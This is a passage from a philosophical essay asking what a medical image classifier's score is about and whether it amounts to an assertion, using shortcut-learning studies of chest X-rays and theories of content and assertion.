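On this approach, "pneumonia 0.85" is about pneumonia because radiologists used the word in their reports as other doctors do, software turned the reports into labels, and training fitted the scores to the labels. Kripke, however, requires each person in the chain to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and neither the software nor the network intends anything. Cappelen and Dever admit this, but reply that Kripke described the human version of something more general, and that theories of content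 should leave out the details that apply only to humans.

It is hard to decide whether labelling errors should affect what a classifier's output means. Suppose that a programmer, Pat, wrongly marks three good borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk, and a program is trained on her labels. If the program's output represents whatever the marked cases have in common, it means something like "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If it represents what Pat meant by the mark, it means "high risk", and the program is wrong when it repeats her errors. Chest X-ray collections contain far more than three wrong labels, so this choice affects which of a classifier's outputs count as wrong.

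To choose between such readings, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who prefers the interpretation that gives the speaker the most knowledge. For example, a man who thinks that faces reveal character looks at a woman, Bea, and says that she has three traits. She has none of them, but a woman in New Zealand whom he has never met has all three. If "she" referred to the stranger, more of his beliefs would be true, but only by luck. If it refers to Bea, he at least knows that she is in front of him. Cappelen and Dever instead prefer the interpretation that gives the most knowledge to the interpreters, the people who read the output, because people attribute content to programs to learn from them.

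If SmartCredit is often badly wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin, its output might mean "high risk" or "a bitcoin speculator, or else high risk". Cappelen and Dever argue that which reading is more informative depends on how many speculators apply to the bank and whether the bank would lend to them anyway. By the same reasoning, two hospitals could both be right to take the same 0.85 as being about different things. Some readers will count that against the principle, although the probability itself already varies with the group of patients.

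The score also has to be about someone. Cappelen and Dever borrow the idea of a mental file, a bundle of information that is about whoever it came from, even if all of it is wrong. On this view, if a radiographer saves a man's X-ray under the name of the woman in the next bed, the score is still about his chest because the pixels came from him. The error is in the record, which lists the score under her name.

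Lastly, something has to connect the category to the person. Philosophers call this predication. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a state does this if its function is to produce judgements that guide action. One of their examples is a wasp trained with sugar to fly towards anything that smells of TNT. Whether the program also presents what it represents as true is a separate question about assertion.

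Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, accept that people who build a diagnostic program want its output to mean that a tumour is malignant or benign, because that is the question they are asking. But the familiar words in the output could mean something else, possibly a category for which no human language has a word. Cappelen and Dever also concede that they haven't refuted the sceptic who thinks that programs have no content at all.

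### The frog and the fly

The appeal to a state's job comes from teleological theories of content, which hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On these theories, a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. Likewise, a state in a frog's brain can represent a fly when no fly is there, because its function is to indicate flies even when it fails to do so.

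This is meant to solve the disjunction problem. Frogs snap at flies, but also at small pellets flicked past them. If the frog's internal state represented whatever triggers it, it would represent "fly or pellet", and the frog would never be wrong. Appealing to functions seems to help, because the frog's ancestors fed on flies, not pellets.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this answer faced the same problem. As Cappelen and Dever report his complaint, if all the small, dark, flying things around were flies, a frog that detected small, dark, flying things would have eaten exactly as well as one that detected flies. Natural selection could not have favoured one over the other, so history does not determine the content. A second difficulty is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person, formed by chance. Because he has no ancestors, the theory implies that he has no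 thoughts about anything. Teleological theorists have replies to both objections, but the debate continues.

A classifier's function is hard to identify because it has more than one possible source. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so if training plays the role of natural selection, the network's function is to match the labels. But the developers and the hospital that bought the program wanted it to find pneumonia, and if their purpose counts, its function is to indicate disease. Cappelen and Dever list the designers' intentions, the program's own equivalent of survival, and the goals of the people and the program taken together as possible sources, without choosing among them.

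If the designers' purpose settled what an output is about, that would quickly answer Fodor's complaint, since people can want to find flies and not small dark things. But this standard is very easy to meet. When someone uses a forked stick to look for underground water, a dip of the stick would represent water, even though the stick responds only to the hands that hold it. One can accept that and say that the stick is unreliable. In that case, a doctor learns very little from knowing that a score is about pneumonia until she also knows what the network responds to.

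### A lung condition and its treatment

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that correlates with the disease in the training images but has no causal connection with it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces such shortcuts to scanners, hospital routines and uneven mixes of patients, among other sources.

The best-known example is pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the trapped air out, and the tube shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined another copy of Rajpurkar's network in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains. The team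 then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain". The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The overall figure looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. Those patients were already being treated and were mostly out of danger. The network did worst on untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal.

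The gap alone doesn't prove that the network used the drains, since a pneumothorax large enough to need a drain may also be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives better evidence. Its networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains in both of the collections it studied. One collection also recorded drains for healthy cases, and there the networks scored images with drains higher even when there was no pneumothorax.

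To keep truth and falsity simple, suppose the hospital's system flags any score of 0.5 or more. It flags one patient who has a drain in place and whose lung has fully re-expanded. It doesn't flag another patient, who walks into the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain. The table shows whether each reading makes the system's output true or false for each patient.

| What the flag represents | Treated patient, flagged | Untreated patient, not flagged |
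|---|---|---|
| Air around the lung now | Wrong | Wrong |
| A chest drain in the picture | Right | Right |
| The label "pneumothorax" | Possibly right | Probably wrong |

The label reading may be right for the treated patient because some public collections put positive labels on images taken after treatment. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits Oakden-Rayner with documenting this problem. Because of it, the study repeated its main result on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel, which brings the labels much closer to the disease.

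The drain reading fits these two patients better, but it can't be quite right either. A network that responded only to drains would have done no better than chance on the cases without them, and this one reached 0.77. It probably tracks some mixture of tubes, air and things nobody has thought of. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar case, a program that recognises stop signs. Strictly, it responds to a very complicated property of photographs, which they call S, and a few strips of coloured tape on a stop sign can be enough to make a photograph of it lack S.

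There is good reason to call the pneumothorax flag on the treated patient false about her lung, and to treat the drain as the explanation of the error rather than as what the flag was about. Oakden-Rayner's team found the problem by looking through the wrong answers, and they could sort right from wrong only because they took the output to be about pneumothorax. The makers and the hospital take it that way too. If the flag instead represented the classifier's own version of S, it could never be wrong, just as a frog could never be wrong if its brain represented "fly or pellet".

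The principle of maximising the reader's knowledge is less helpful here. If the flag is about drains, a doctor learns something she could see for herself. If it is about pneumothorax, she will rarely gain knowledge in the cases that matter, those of patients without drains, because only 60% of the network's positive results were correct for them, compared with 90% for patients with drains.

Drains are still a standard test case. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) notes that a second team found the same pattern in both CheXpert and the NIH images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) shows how to separate the candidates. The team trained a network on images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain, then tested it on images in which all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax are equally common. A network that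 followed only drains would score no better than chance on that test. CheXpert doesn't record which patients had drains, so the team trained another network to find them and kept the images it was most confident about. The drain labels therefore depend partly on a second classifier's scores.

Another method is to edit the image and see how the score changes. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds realistic signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray. Existing classifiers gave the edited X-rays higher scores for other diseases as well. Some of that may be reasonable, since fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia. But if any abnormality raises the pneumonia score, the score is closer to a measure of how unhealthy the chest looks.

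### Hospitals and scanners

Zech's team studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the other two collections (1.2% and 1.0%), partly because most Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray, and partly because the software that labelled their reports counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as possible.

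A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. Its AUC was 0.733 on the NIH images alone, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would give an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, helped by the metal markers that technicians place in the frame to show left and right.

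They then tested whether the difference in prevalence was responsible. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

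Relying on the hospital to predict pneumonia did not make the joint network's score about hospitals, because a claim can be about one thing and rest on evidence about another. A doctor who says a patient probably has flu, mainly because half the town has it, is still talking about the patient. Mount Sinai patients were more likely to carry a pneumonia label, so a higher score for one of them could be a good estimate.

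Still, the score may mislead whoever reads it. Suppose two men have identical lungs, but the network gives one of them a higher score, 0.85, because of a metal marker in the corner of his image. That score may be right as an estimate based on the whole image, but it is too high as a description of his lungs. If a doctor reads it as a description of his lungs and then raises it because pneumonia is common in her hospital, she counts the same fact twice, since the marker has already raised the score for that reason. To find out whether the score depends on the marker, someone would have to swap the two men's markers and see whether the score changes.

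DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the way several teams had built COVID-19 classifiers early in the pandemic. The positive images were 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Replacing the left-right marker on a negative image with one in the style of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds.

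This is very close to Fodor's frog. In the training images, "has COVID-19" and "comes from the web collection" were true of exactly the same pictures, so no amount of training on them could favour the disease over the source. If the output represents what the positive images shared, the disease and the source are equally good answers. Only the intentions of the people who built and used the classifiers make the output about COVID-19, and on that reading many of the classifiers' high scores were wrong. The markers also differ from those at Mount Sinai, where patients were in fact sicker, because the link between marker style and COVID-19 existed only because developers had combined the two sets of images.

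The networks did use some real signs of the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, it clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, and also altered markers and borders. They estimated that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They also warned that tests at other hospitals won't expose every shortcut. Networks can detect a patient's sex in X-rays from almost any hospital, so if more men than women are infected, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still do well in those tests.

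Collecting images more carefully helps somewhat. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four sets of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in the set that computer scientists had assembled but in none of the three that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave's second experiment took its positive images from one of those three, a Spanish set, and its negative images from another collection in the same region. The networks trained on these images still did badly on images from elsewhere, so a collection without these two shortcuts can still allow others.

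Shortcuts can also be invisible to the people checking for them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that the same team's earlier Alzheimer's classifiers had used patients' sex and race, though nobody could see the cues in the brain scans. *Mask of Truth*, which covered up parts of medical images to test what networks relied on, found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For the eye disease glaucoma, it found none in the performance figures, but heat maps couldn't rule them out because a network may use the wrong feature of the right part of the eye. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that many developers now start from the same large pretrained networks, so one hidden shortcut could turn up in many products.

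### Knees that hurt

In all these cases, the label came from people or software trying to name a disease. Pierson and colleagues (2021) used a different kind of label. Black patients and patients on low incomes report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays get the same standard arthritis grade. Some researchers had inferred that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. But the standard grades may instead miss features of the knee that cause pain, as Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains.

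Pierson's team trained a network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain each patient had reported on a questionnaire. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 from another 1,295 people for validation. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates this result when it credits the network with eliminating racial disparities in the reading of X-rays, because more than half of the gap in pain remained unexplained. But it is right that training a network to copy radiologists treats their judgement as the truth, so the network can't show what they have all been missing.

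This is awkward for Babushkina and Votsis. The labels came from patients describing their own knees, so even an output that was only about the label would be about something in a patient's life. It doesn't follow that the output is about damage to the knee. A network that can detect from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoids beans might also recognise the clinic, the scanner or the patient's race, and predict more pain for groups that report more of it. Its predictions about pain could then be true without giving a doctor any new information about the joint.

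Comparing patients of the same race and income at the same clinic would help to decide between the two readings. If the network's predictions still follow pain among these patients, something in the picture of the knee is probably responsible. The choice of reading also affects whether the output is correct for a given patient. When the network predicts severe pain for a woman who says her knee feels fine, the output is wrong if it is about what she would report, but it may still be right if it is about the state of her knee, since badly worn joints don't always hurt.

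## What assertion requires beyond content

Suppose that "pneumonia 0.85" is about the man's lungs. The X-ray and a medical student's sketch of his lungs are about them too, but neither is a claim that he is ill. Philosophers disagree about what makes a representation a claim, and some think that nothing beyond its content is needed.

Cappelen and Dever describe a dispute on this point between Scott Soames and Peter Hanks. Both start their explanations of representation with the act of applying a property to a thing. Soames thinks someone can do this without committing herself to the thing's having the property, as when she pictures a door as red while knowing that it is white. Judging that the door is red adds that commitment. Hanks thinks the commitment is part of the act. For him, to apply "green" to something is to sort it with the green things, whether by putting it on a pile, grouping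 it with them in thought or calling it green, and the sorting is right or wrong depending on the thing's colour.

If Hanks is right, a classifier may commit itself just by classifying. He counts even wasps trained to find TNT, which apply the property of smelling like TNT to an object by flying to it. But the wasp then searches the object for sugar, so the sorting guides what it does next. A classifier returns a score and processes the next image in the same way, whatever the score was. A coin-sorting machine drops each coin into the right tube, and few people would say that it has committed itself to anything about the coins. If the wasp differs from that machine, the difference is probably in what the wasp does after sorting, and in that respect the classifier resembles the machine.

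The classifier gives a patient separate scores for pneumonia, fluid and an enlarged heart, and these scores don't place the patient in any one group. The sorting happens when people choose a threshold and the system flags every score above it, so it isn't clear that the classifier itself sorts patients.

Training also gives some support to Soames. A network scores each training image many times, and its early scores are little better than guesses. Engineers later run it on altered images, for instance with the left-right marker swapped, to see whether the score changes. All these scores come from the same kind of computation that scored the man in the emergency department. If every such computation is a commitment, the program had committed itself to thousands of falsehoods before any doctor used it. Hanks could accept that, because a false commitment is still a commitment. But then commitment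 no longer distinguishes a score that a doctor receives from one that an engineer throws away, and a theory of assertion should be able to distinguish them.

Hanks also has to explain sentences like "if this is pneumonia, repeat the X-ray", which apply "pneumonia" to a case without committing the doctor to that diagnosis. In *An Act-Based Approach to Assertibles and Instantiables*, Simonelli (2026) objects more broadly that existing theories of this kind cover only some of the contents that people can assert. Cappelen and Dever don't settle the matter. One sympathises with Hanks, and the other doubts that assertion is a real category. For the sake of argument, they side with Soames and ask what assertion requires beyond content. They list four families of theory, which define assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments it brings, and they leave it to others to find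 out whether a program could satisfy any of them.

### Norms: asserting only what one knows

The best-known norm of assertion is Williamson's knowledge rule, under which one must assert something only if one knows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an utterance counts as an assertion because the rule applies to it, whether or not the speaker obeys it. A liar, for example, breaks the rule but still makes an assertion.

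Williamson uses a lottery to support the rule that one should assert only what one knows. The draw has taken place, but nobody has seen the result. A friend tells a ticket holder, "Your ticket did not win." Most people feel that the friend shouldn't have said this, however many tickets there were. The rule explains why, because the friend had only a probability to go on and so didn't know that the ticket had lost. If "pneumonia 0.85" were a flat claim that the patient has pneumonia, it would seem to break the rule in the same way.

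A rule has to be in force before anyone can break it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, quote the philosopher Peter Pagin's comparison with chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force. A cat that knocks a pawn forward two squares is not playing chess. If the knowledge rule applies only to speakers who understand or accept it, it doesn't apply to a classifier. A high score for a healthy man is then wrong as a map can be wrong, but it breaks no rule of speech.

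Chess programs make this conclusion less secure. Hardly anyone would say that the early ones understood the rules, yet they could still make illegal moves, because people treated their outputs as moves and held their operators to the result. A hospital could likewise treat a classifier's scores as statements to doctors, and then the knowledge rule might apply to them too. In chess, though, the operators lost the game, not the programs. The knowledge rule doesn't determine what makes someone or something subject to it, which is the point in dispute for classifiers.

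The usual objection to the rule is that it is too strict. If a man tells a friend that he has a cat at home, not knowing that thieves have just taken it, he breaks the rule even though he says what he should. Williamson replies that the man was reasonable but still broke the rule. Jennifer Lackey's example of a teacher, Stella, is more relevant to machines. Stella believes in creationism, but she recognises that the evidence favours evolution and teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she can't know it, yet she seems right to say it. Lackey concludes that a speaker needs only grounds good enough to make it rational for her to believe what she asserts.

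Lackey's norm looks easier for a classifier to meet because it doesn't require belief, only grounds that make belief rational for the speaker. A well-calibrated score could count as good grounds, but there must still be a speaker who could have believed the claim. Stella, the creationist teacher in Lackey's example, could have believed the evolutionary theory she taught.

A norm of accurate reproduction fits the screen better. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of language models, separates assertion from acts such as reading aloud, quoting and reciting. Someone who reads aloud has to say what is on the page, whatever she knows or believes about it. Similarly, the software that draws the doctor's display has to show the number the network computes. If the network computes 0.85 for a man who turns out to be healthy, the display is still correct if it shows 0.85 and at fault if it shows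 0.58.

### Effects: changing what people take for granted

Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation begins with what the participants jointly take for granted. If someone makes an assertion and the others accept it, they add its content to these shared assumptions and rule out the possibilities that conflict with it. Suppose a doctor and a radiologist take a man's cough and fever for granted but leave open whether he has pneumonia, a tumour, both or neither. If the radiologist says "he has pneumonia" and the doctor accepts it, they leave open only whether he also has a tumour.

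"Pneumonia 0.85" rules out none of the four. When it appears on the screen, the two of them take for granted that the classifier returned 0.85 and can rule out only that it returned something else. Any event in plain view has a similar effect. If the man coughed up blood in front of them, they would take that for granted too, but his cough wouldn't be an assertion.

By Stalnaker's test, a flag can come fairly close to an assertion if the hospital has decided how staff should respond to it. Stalnaker requires only that people accept a content for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they believe it. In a department that moves every flagged scan to the front of the queue, staff proceed as if those patients may be urgent cases, without discussing it first.

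An assertion changes what people take for granted for the rest of a conversation, but so does a supposition or conjecture, such as "Let's suppose it's a tumour." Stalnaker says this himself. The effect therefore can't define assertion.

The classifier also takes no account of what the people around it already accept, so it is not a participant in their conversation, even though its output affects it. On Stalnaker's rules, an assertion should not repeat something that everyone takes for granted, since that would be trying to do what has already been done. A classifier scores the man's fifth X-ray just as it scored his first, even if the whole ward has known about his pneumonia for a week.

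In Pagin's own theory, an assertion is an utterance that is prima facie informative. By default, the hearer responds by raising her confidence in the content above one half. But at the hospital where only 5% of X-ray patients have pneumonia, a doctor who corrects the man's 0.85 for prevalence will raise her confidence only to about 0.23. She has learned a lot from the output but still thinks he probably doesn't have pneumonia. Also by default, the speaker says something partly because she believes it is true, so the cause of the utterance matters as well as its effect.

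### Causes: intending to be believed

The standard theory of this kind comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's work on meaning. On this theory, a speaker asserts something to a hearer if she has three intentions:

1. She intends the hearer to believe it.
2. She intends the hearer to recognise that intention.
3. She intends the hearer to believe it at least partly for that reason.

The third intention separates telling from showing. If a radiologist hands a doctor an X-ray, the white patch may convince the doctor whatever the radiologist wanted her to think. If the radiologist says "it's pneumonia", the doctor relies partly on the fact that the radiologist meant her to believe it. The classifier's score is like the X-ray, because the doctor relies on how well the program performed in tests and doesn't need to consider whether it has any intentions. Williams and Bayne give the example of ants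 that happen to trace a true sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand, without telling anyone anything.

The classifier fails at the first intention, but many human assertions would fail too. A radiologist who signs a report for an archive that nobody may ever open may have no reader in mind. A suspect may repeat his story to detectives who he knows will never believe him. Peter Strawson also found that a speaker could have all three intentions and secretly want the hearer to think that she didn't. He added a fourth intention to exclude this case, but a speaker with a more elaborate secret of the same kind could have all four.

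One response is to treat intentions as unimportant. Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an argument by Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller about airport announcements. If an employee announces a gate change, she makes an assertion. If a computer plays the same words through the same loudspeaker, passengers learn the same thing and trust it for much the same reasons. It then seems arbitrary to deny that the computer's announcement is an assertion just because it was made without intention.

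Almotahari replies that the best human assertions depend on a kind of respect, meaning a disposition to consider the hearer's purposes when deciding what to say. When people cooperate, such respect calls for respect in return. Since nobody owes a language model this respect, he concludes that language models don't have the disposition. The case against classifiers is at least as strong. A radiologist who knows that the doctor is about to send a patient home may mention a faint patch that she would leave out of a routine report. A classifier receives only pixels, so it returns the same probability whether the reader is a surgeon or a student practising on old films.

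Almotahari's argument starts from successful, cooperative speech, but many assertions aren't like that. A bored airport clerk may make assertions without caring whether anyone catches their flight. Almotahari would presumably say that the clerk, unlike the computer, is capable of caring, but then the theory requires a certain kind of speaker more than a certain cause for each utterance.

### Commitments: giving reasons and taking things back

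Brandom holds that anyone who makes a claim takes on a duty to give reasons for it if asked, which is why his parrot claims nothing. Suppose the doctor looks at the man's pneumonia score of 0.85 and asks, "Why pneumonia?" The closest thing to an answer that many classifiers provide is a heat map, which in this case shows a bright patch over the man's lower right lung.

A radiologist who pointed to the same place would also describe it, perhaps as a dense white area with the airways showing through as dark branches. That description is a further claim that supports pneumonia and counts against some other diagnoses, and a colleague can dispute it. The heat map gives only a location. Rajpurkar's team built the map for each disease from the same grids of numbers, changing only the weights, so the maps for pneumonia and for fluid could highlight the same patch. The doctor could not learn from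 either map which features of the patch favoured one disease over the other.

A heat map is better evidence about the score than about the patient. If the bright patch lies over a chest drain or a metal marker, the doctor has good reason to distrust the score. A person who discovered that she had based her diagnosis on a metal marker would withdraw it, but the program can display the score alongside the map that undermines it.

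Experienced radiologists sometimes can't say more than "it just looks like pneumonia", but they are still making a claim. This is consistent with Brandom's view, which requires a duty to give reasons, even if people sometimes fail to fulfil it. Colleagues can fault a radiologist who has nothing to add. Attaching a language model that writes "dense patch with visible airways" next to the score would not be enough for assertion. The doctor would have words of the right kind, but would still need to find out whether they had anything to do with how the network arrived at 0.85.

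John MacFarlane holds that a speaker who asserts something commits herself to retracting it if it turns out to be untrue. Michael Rescorla thinks that no norm restricts what people may assert in the first place, but that a speaker who is challenged must either defend the claim or retract it.

Suppose the maker discovers a year later that its program scores images from portable scanners too high. The man's X-ray came from a portable scanner. The maker retrains the network, and its scores for such images come down. Does the retraining withdraw the 0.85 that the program gave the man's X-ray?

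*Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) defines a retraction as a new speech act in which the speaker tells the same hearer that an earlier claim is false. The speaker must have stopped believing the claim and must think that the hearer still finds it credible. In the paper's example, a legal assistant relies on an outdated rule and tells a client that she has 30 days to appeal, then learns that she has only 15. A duty to say only what one believes does not require the assistant to correct this, because the original statement was honest. The paper therefore adds a duty of "persistent honesty", which forbids leaving the hearer with a claim that the speaker no longer believes.

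Retraining a classifier changes its scores for future images but does not retract its earlier ones. If a man's X-ray scored 0.85 before retraining, his file still shows 0.85 afterward, and his doctor hears nothing. If the hospital runs the same X-ray again and gets 0.30, the file now holds two conflicting numbers. A person has to mark the earlier one as wrong and tell the doctor.

A recall comes closer, especially if the maker sends a notice explaining that certain scores were too high. But the notice goes to hospitals and may never reach the doctor who acted on the man's score. Although the notice comes from the maker, the recall alone doesn't show that the maker was asserting something all along, because companies also recall products that make no claims, such as cars with faulty brakes.

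Icard and colleagues also consider a second version of their case, in which the assistant learns the rule after the time for an appeal has run out. If only consequences matter, the assistant may then keep quiet, since speaking up can no longer prevent the harm, but persistent honesty still requires the correction. If the man turned out to have a tumour and died of it, a corrected score would not help him. His family could still reasonably want someone to tell them that the number had been wrong, though they would hardly expect the program to do it.

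The duty to withdraw is too weak to define assertion by itself, since someone who guesses the weight of a cake also withdraws the guess when the scales show it is wrong. Brandom's duty to give reasons better distinguishes assertion from guessing, because nobody has to defend a guess. But both duties need someone to bear them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments and entitlements of speech always hold between particular speakers, so treating a chatbot as a speaker leaves a gap where one of the parties should be. A doctor who asks a classifier "why pneumonia?" faces the same gap, because nothing in the classifier owes her the answer she could demand from a colleague.

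### A descriptive function and a speaker open to sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two conditions that anything capable of assertion must meet. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are meant to be true or informative. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

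Butlin and Viebahn apply the conditions to language models. A model trained only to predict the next word fails the first condition, which requires a descriptive function, because the function of its outputs is to be likely continuations of a text. Developers can train it further to give correct answers or stick to reliable sources, and its outputs may then acquire a descriptive function. Butlin and Viebahn think the model still isn't open to sanction.

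A supervised classifier seems to acquire a descriptive function more easily than a language model does. From the first batch of images, its training rewards agreement with labels that developers chose to record disease. It doesn't need the later stage of training that would shift a language model from producing likely text to producing accurate results.

The difference is smaller, however, when the labels come from software that extracts them from radiologists' reports. The network then learns to predict part of what a report would contain, which is fairly close to predicting text. Its function of describing patients comes partly from what people do after training. Makers test it, hospitals buy it to find disease, and they would presumably stop using it if it didn't. Williams and Bayne make a similar point about chatbots, which people keep using because the outputs are informative often enough.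 A classifier can meet this condition without fine-tuning for truthfulness, but so can a fuel gauge, which nobody considers a speaker. Whether a classifier's outputs are assertions therefore depends mostly on sanction.

Williams and Bayne explain that Butlin and Viebahn divide openness to sanction into three parts. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. The classifier meets the first requirement. Ambinder's team counted how many women with each mammogram result had cancer, and doctors can learn from such figures when to discount a program's output.

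The sensitivity requirement is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may meet it, because people's ratings of their answers help shape the chatbots. The man's classifier has fixed weights, so its next score would be the same even if every doctor in the hospital stopped trusting it. A maker could change that by adding a "disagree" button and having the system recalibrate itself after 50 presses. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that has such a button and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to its reputation in a way, but it still seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

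Butlin and Viebahn think that assertion also requires an interest in being believed. A radiologist whose reports are often wrong may lose her colleagues' trust, and perhaps her job. Bad results may reduce sales for the maker of a classifier, but the classifier itself loses nothing. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require either consciousness or caring about something. The "penalty" in training isn't a sanction either, since the training program could carry out the same steps with the sign reversed and the quantity labeled a reward.

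Someone might object that interests have more to do with why people usually speak carefully than with whether they are asserting anything. A dying man who names his killer makes an assertion, even though he has no reputation left to protect. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he learned to speak among people who could hold him to his word, and that he may still care about being believed. That reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a program that has never cared about anything. If they are right, the classifier meets the first condition more easily than a chatbot does but fails the second more clearly, since what people think of it doesn't even affect its weights.

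### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne look for a middle position. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" has done something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may only half understand the word and probably cares little about her reputation for accuracy. They call this proto-assertion and compare it to a child's first unsteady steps, which are not quite walking.

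Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are proto-asserters too. Philosophers have objected that chatbots don't understand what they output, lack beliefs and intentions, can't reason about other minds and aren't subject to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne answer that most of these abilities come in degrees, and that chatbots have some of them in part. Others, such as Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, hold that asserting and promising are all-or-nothing, like betting.

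A self-recalibrating thermometer poses a problem for this position because it meets two of the three requirements for sanction, and so might count as a proto-asserter. Williams and Bayne reply that it lacks nearly everything else typical of asserters. The table extends their comparison to the man's classifier.

| Feature | Self-recalibrating thermometer | X-ray classifier | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
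| Outputs have the job of being accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes, after suitable training |
| Defends or explains its outputs | No | At most a heat map | Often |
| Moves between stating, asking and pretending | No | No | Apparently |
| Changes in response to correction | Recalibrates | Only if someone retrains it | Often, within a conversation |
| Understands its outputs | No | Little sign of it | Perhaps in part |

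The classifier is much more like the thermometer than like the chatbot, though unlike the thermometer it doesn't recalibrate itself. The classifier's network is far more complicated than a thermometer, but complexity alone doesn't bring it closer to asserting. Whether any of its internal states resemble beliefs is a separate question. The toddler's "Zoo!" answers a question that someone asked her, and she may go on to say "lion!" if her mother asks what she saw. The classifier returns the same scores for the same pixels, and those scores aren't part of a conversation.

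On this view, the answer could change if makers gave classifiers more abilities. Williams and Bayne accept that a thermometer would begin to look like a proto-asserter if it could defend its readings, switch between kinds of speech and form belief-like states. A product that joined a classifier to a chatbot might therefore qualify even if the classifier alone did not. Neri Marsili, in the abstract of a talk on machine communication, goes further and argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. That would explain why hospital staff can experience a flag that reorders their queue as an assertion, although nothing in the program intends anyone to believe it.

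### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes a different approach that is not limited to chatbots. He argues that the text a chatbot produces is literally meaningless, because there is no speaker with intentions, but that people use it in a game of make-believe in which a fictional character is speaking. He draws on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which ordinary objects serve as props. A banana can be a dagger in a play, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended.

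People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks people learn from calculators and chatbots in much the same way. He quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who writes of asking calculators and thermometers questions and getting answers. Sosa presumably knows that thermometers don't literally answer questions, and Mallory takes him to be engaging in make-believe.

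The account extends easily to the classifier. In the game, the doctor asks whether the man has pneumonia, and a fictional colleague tells her that the chance is 85%. Whether she should rely on the number is a separate question for Mallory, and the answer depends on the real network and the data behind it. The account also explains how a doctor who says "the AI thinks it's pneumonia" can pass on useful information without believing that the program thinks.

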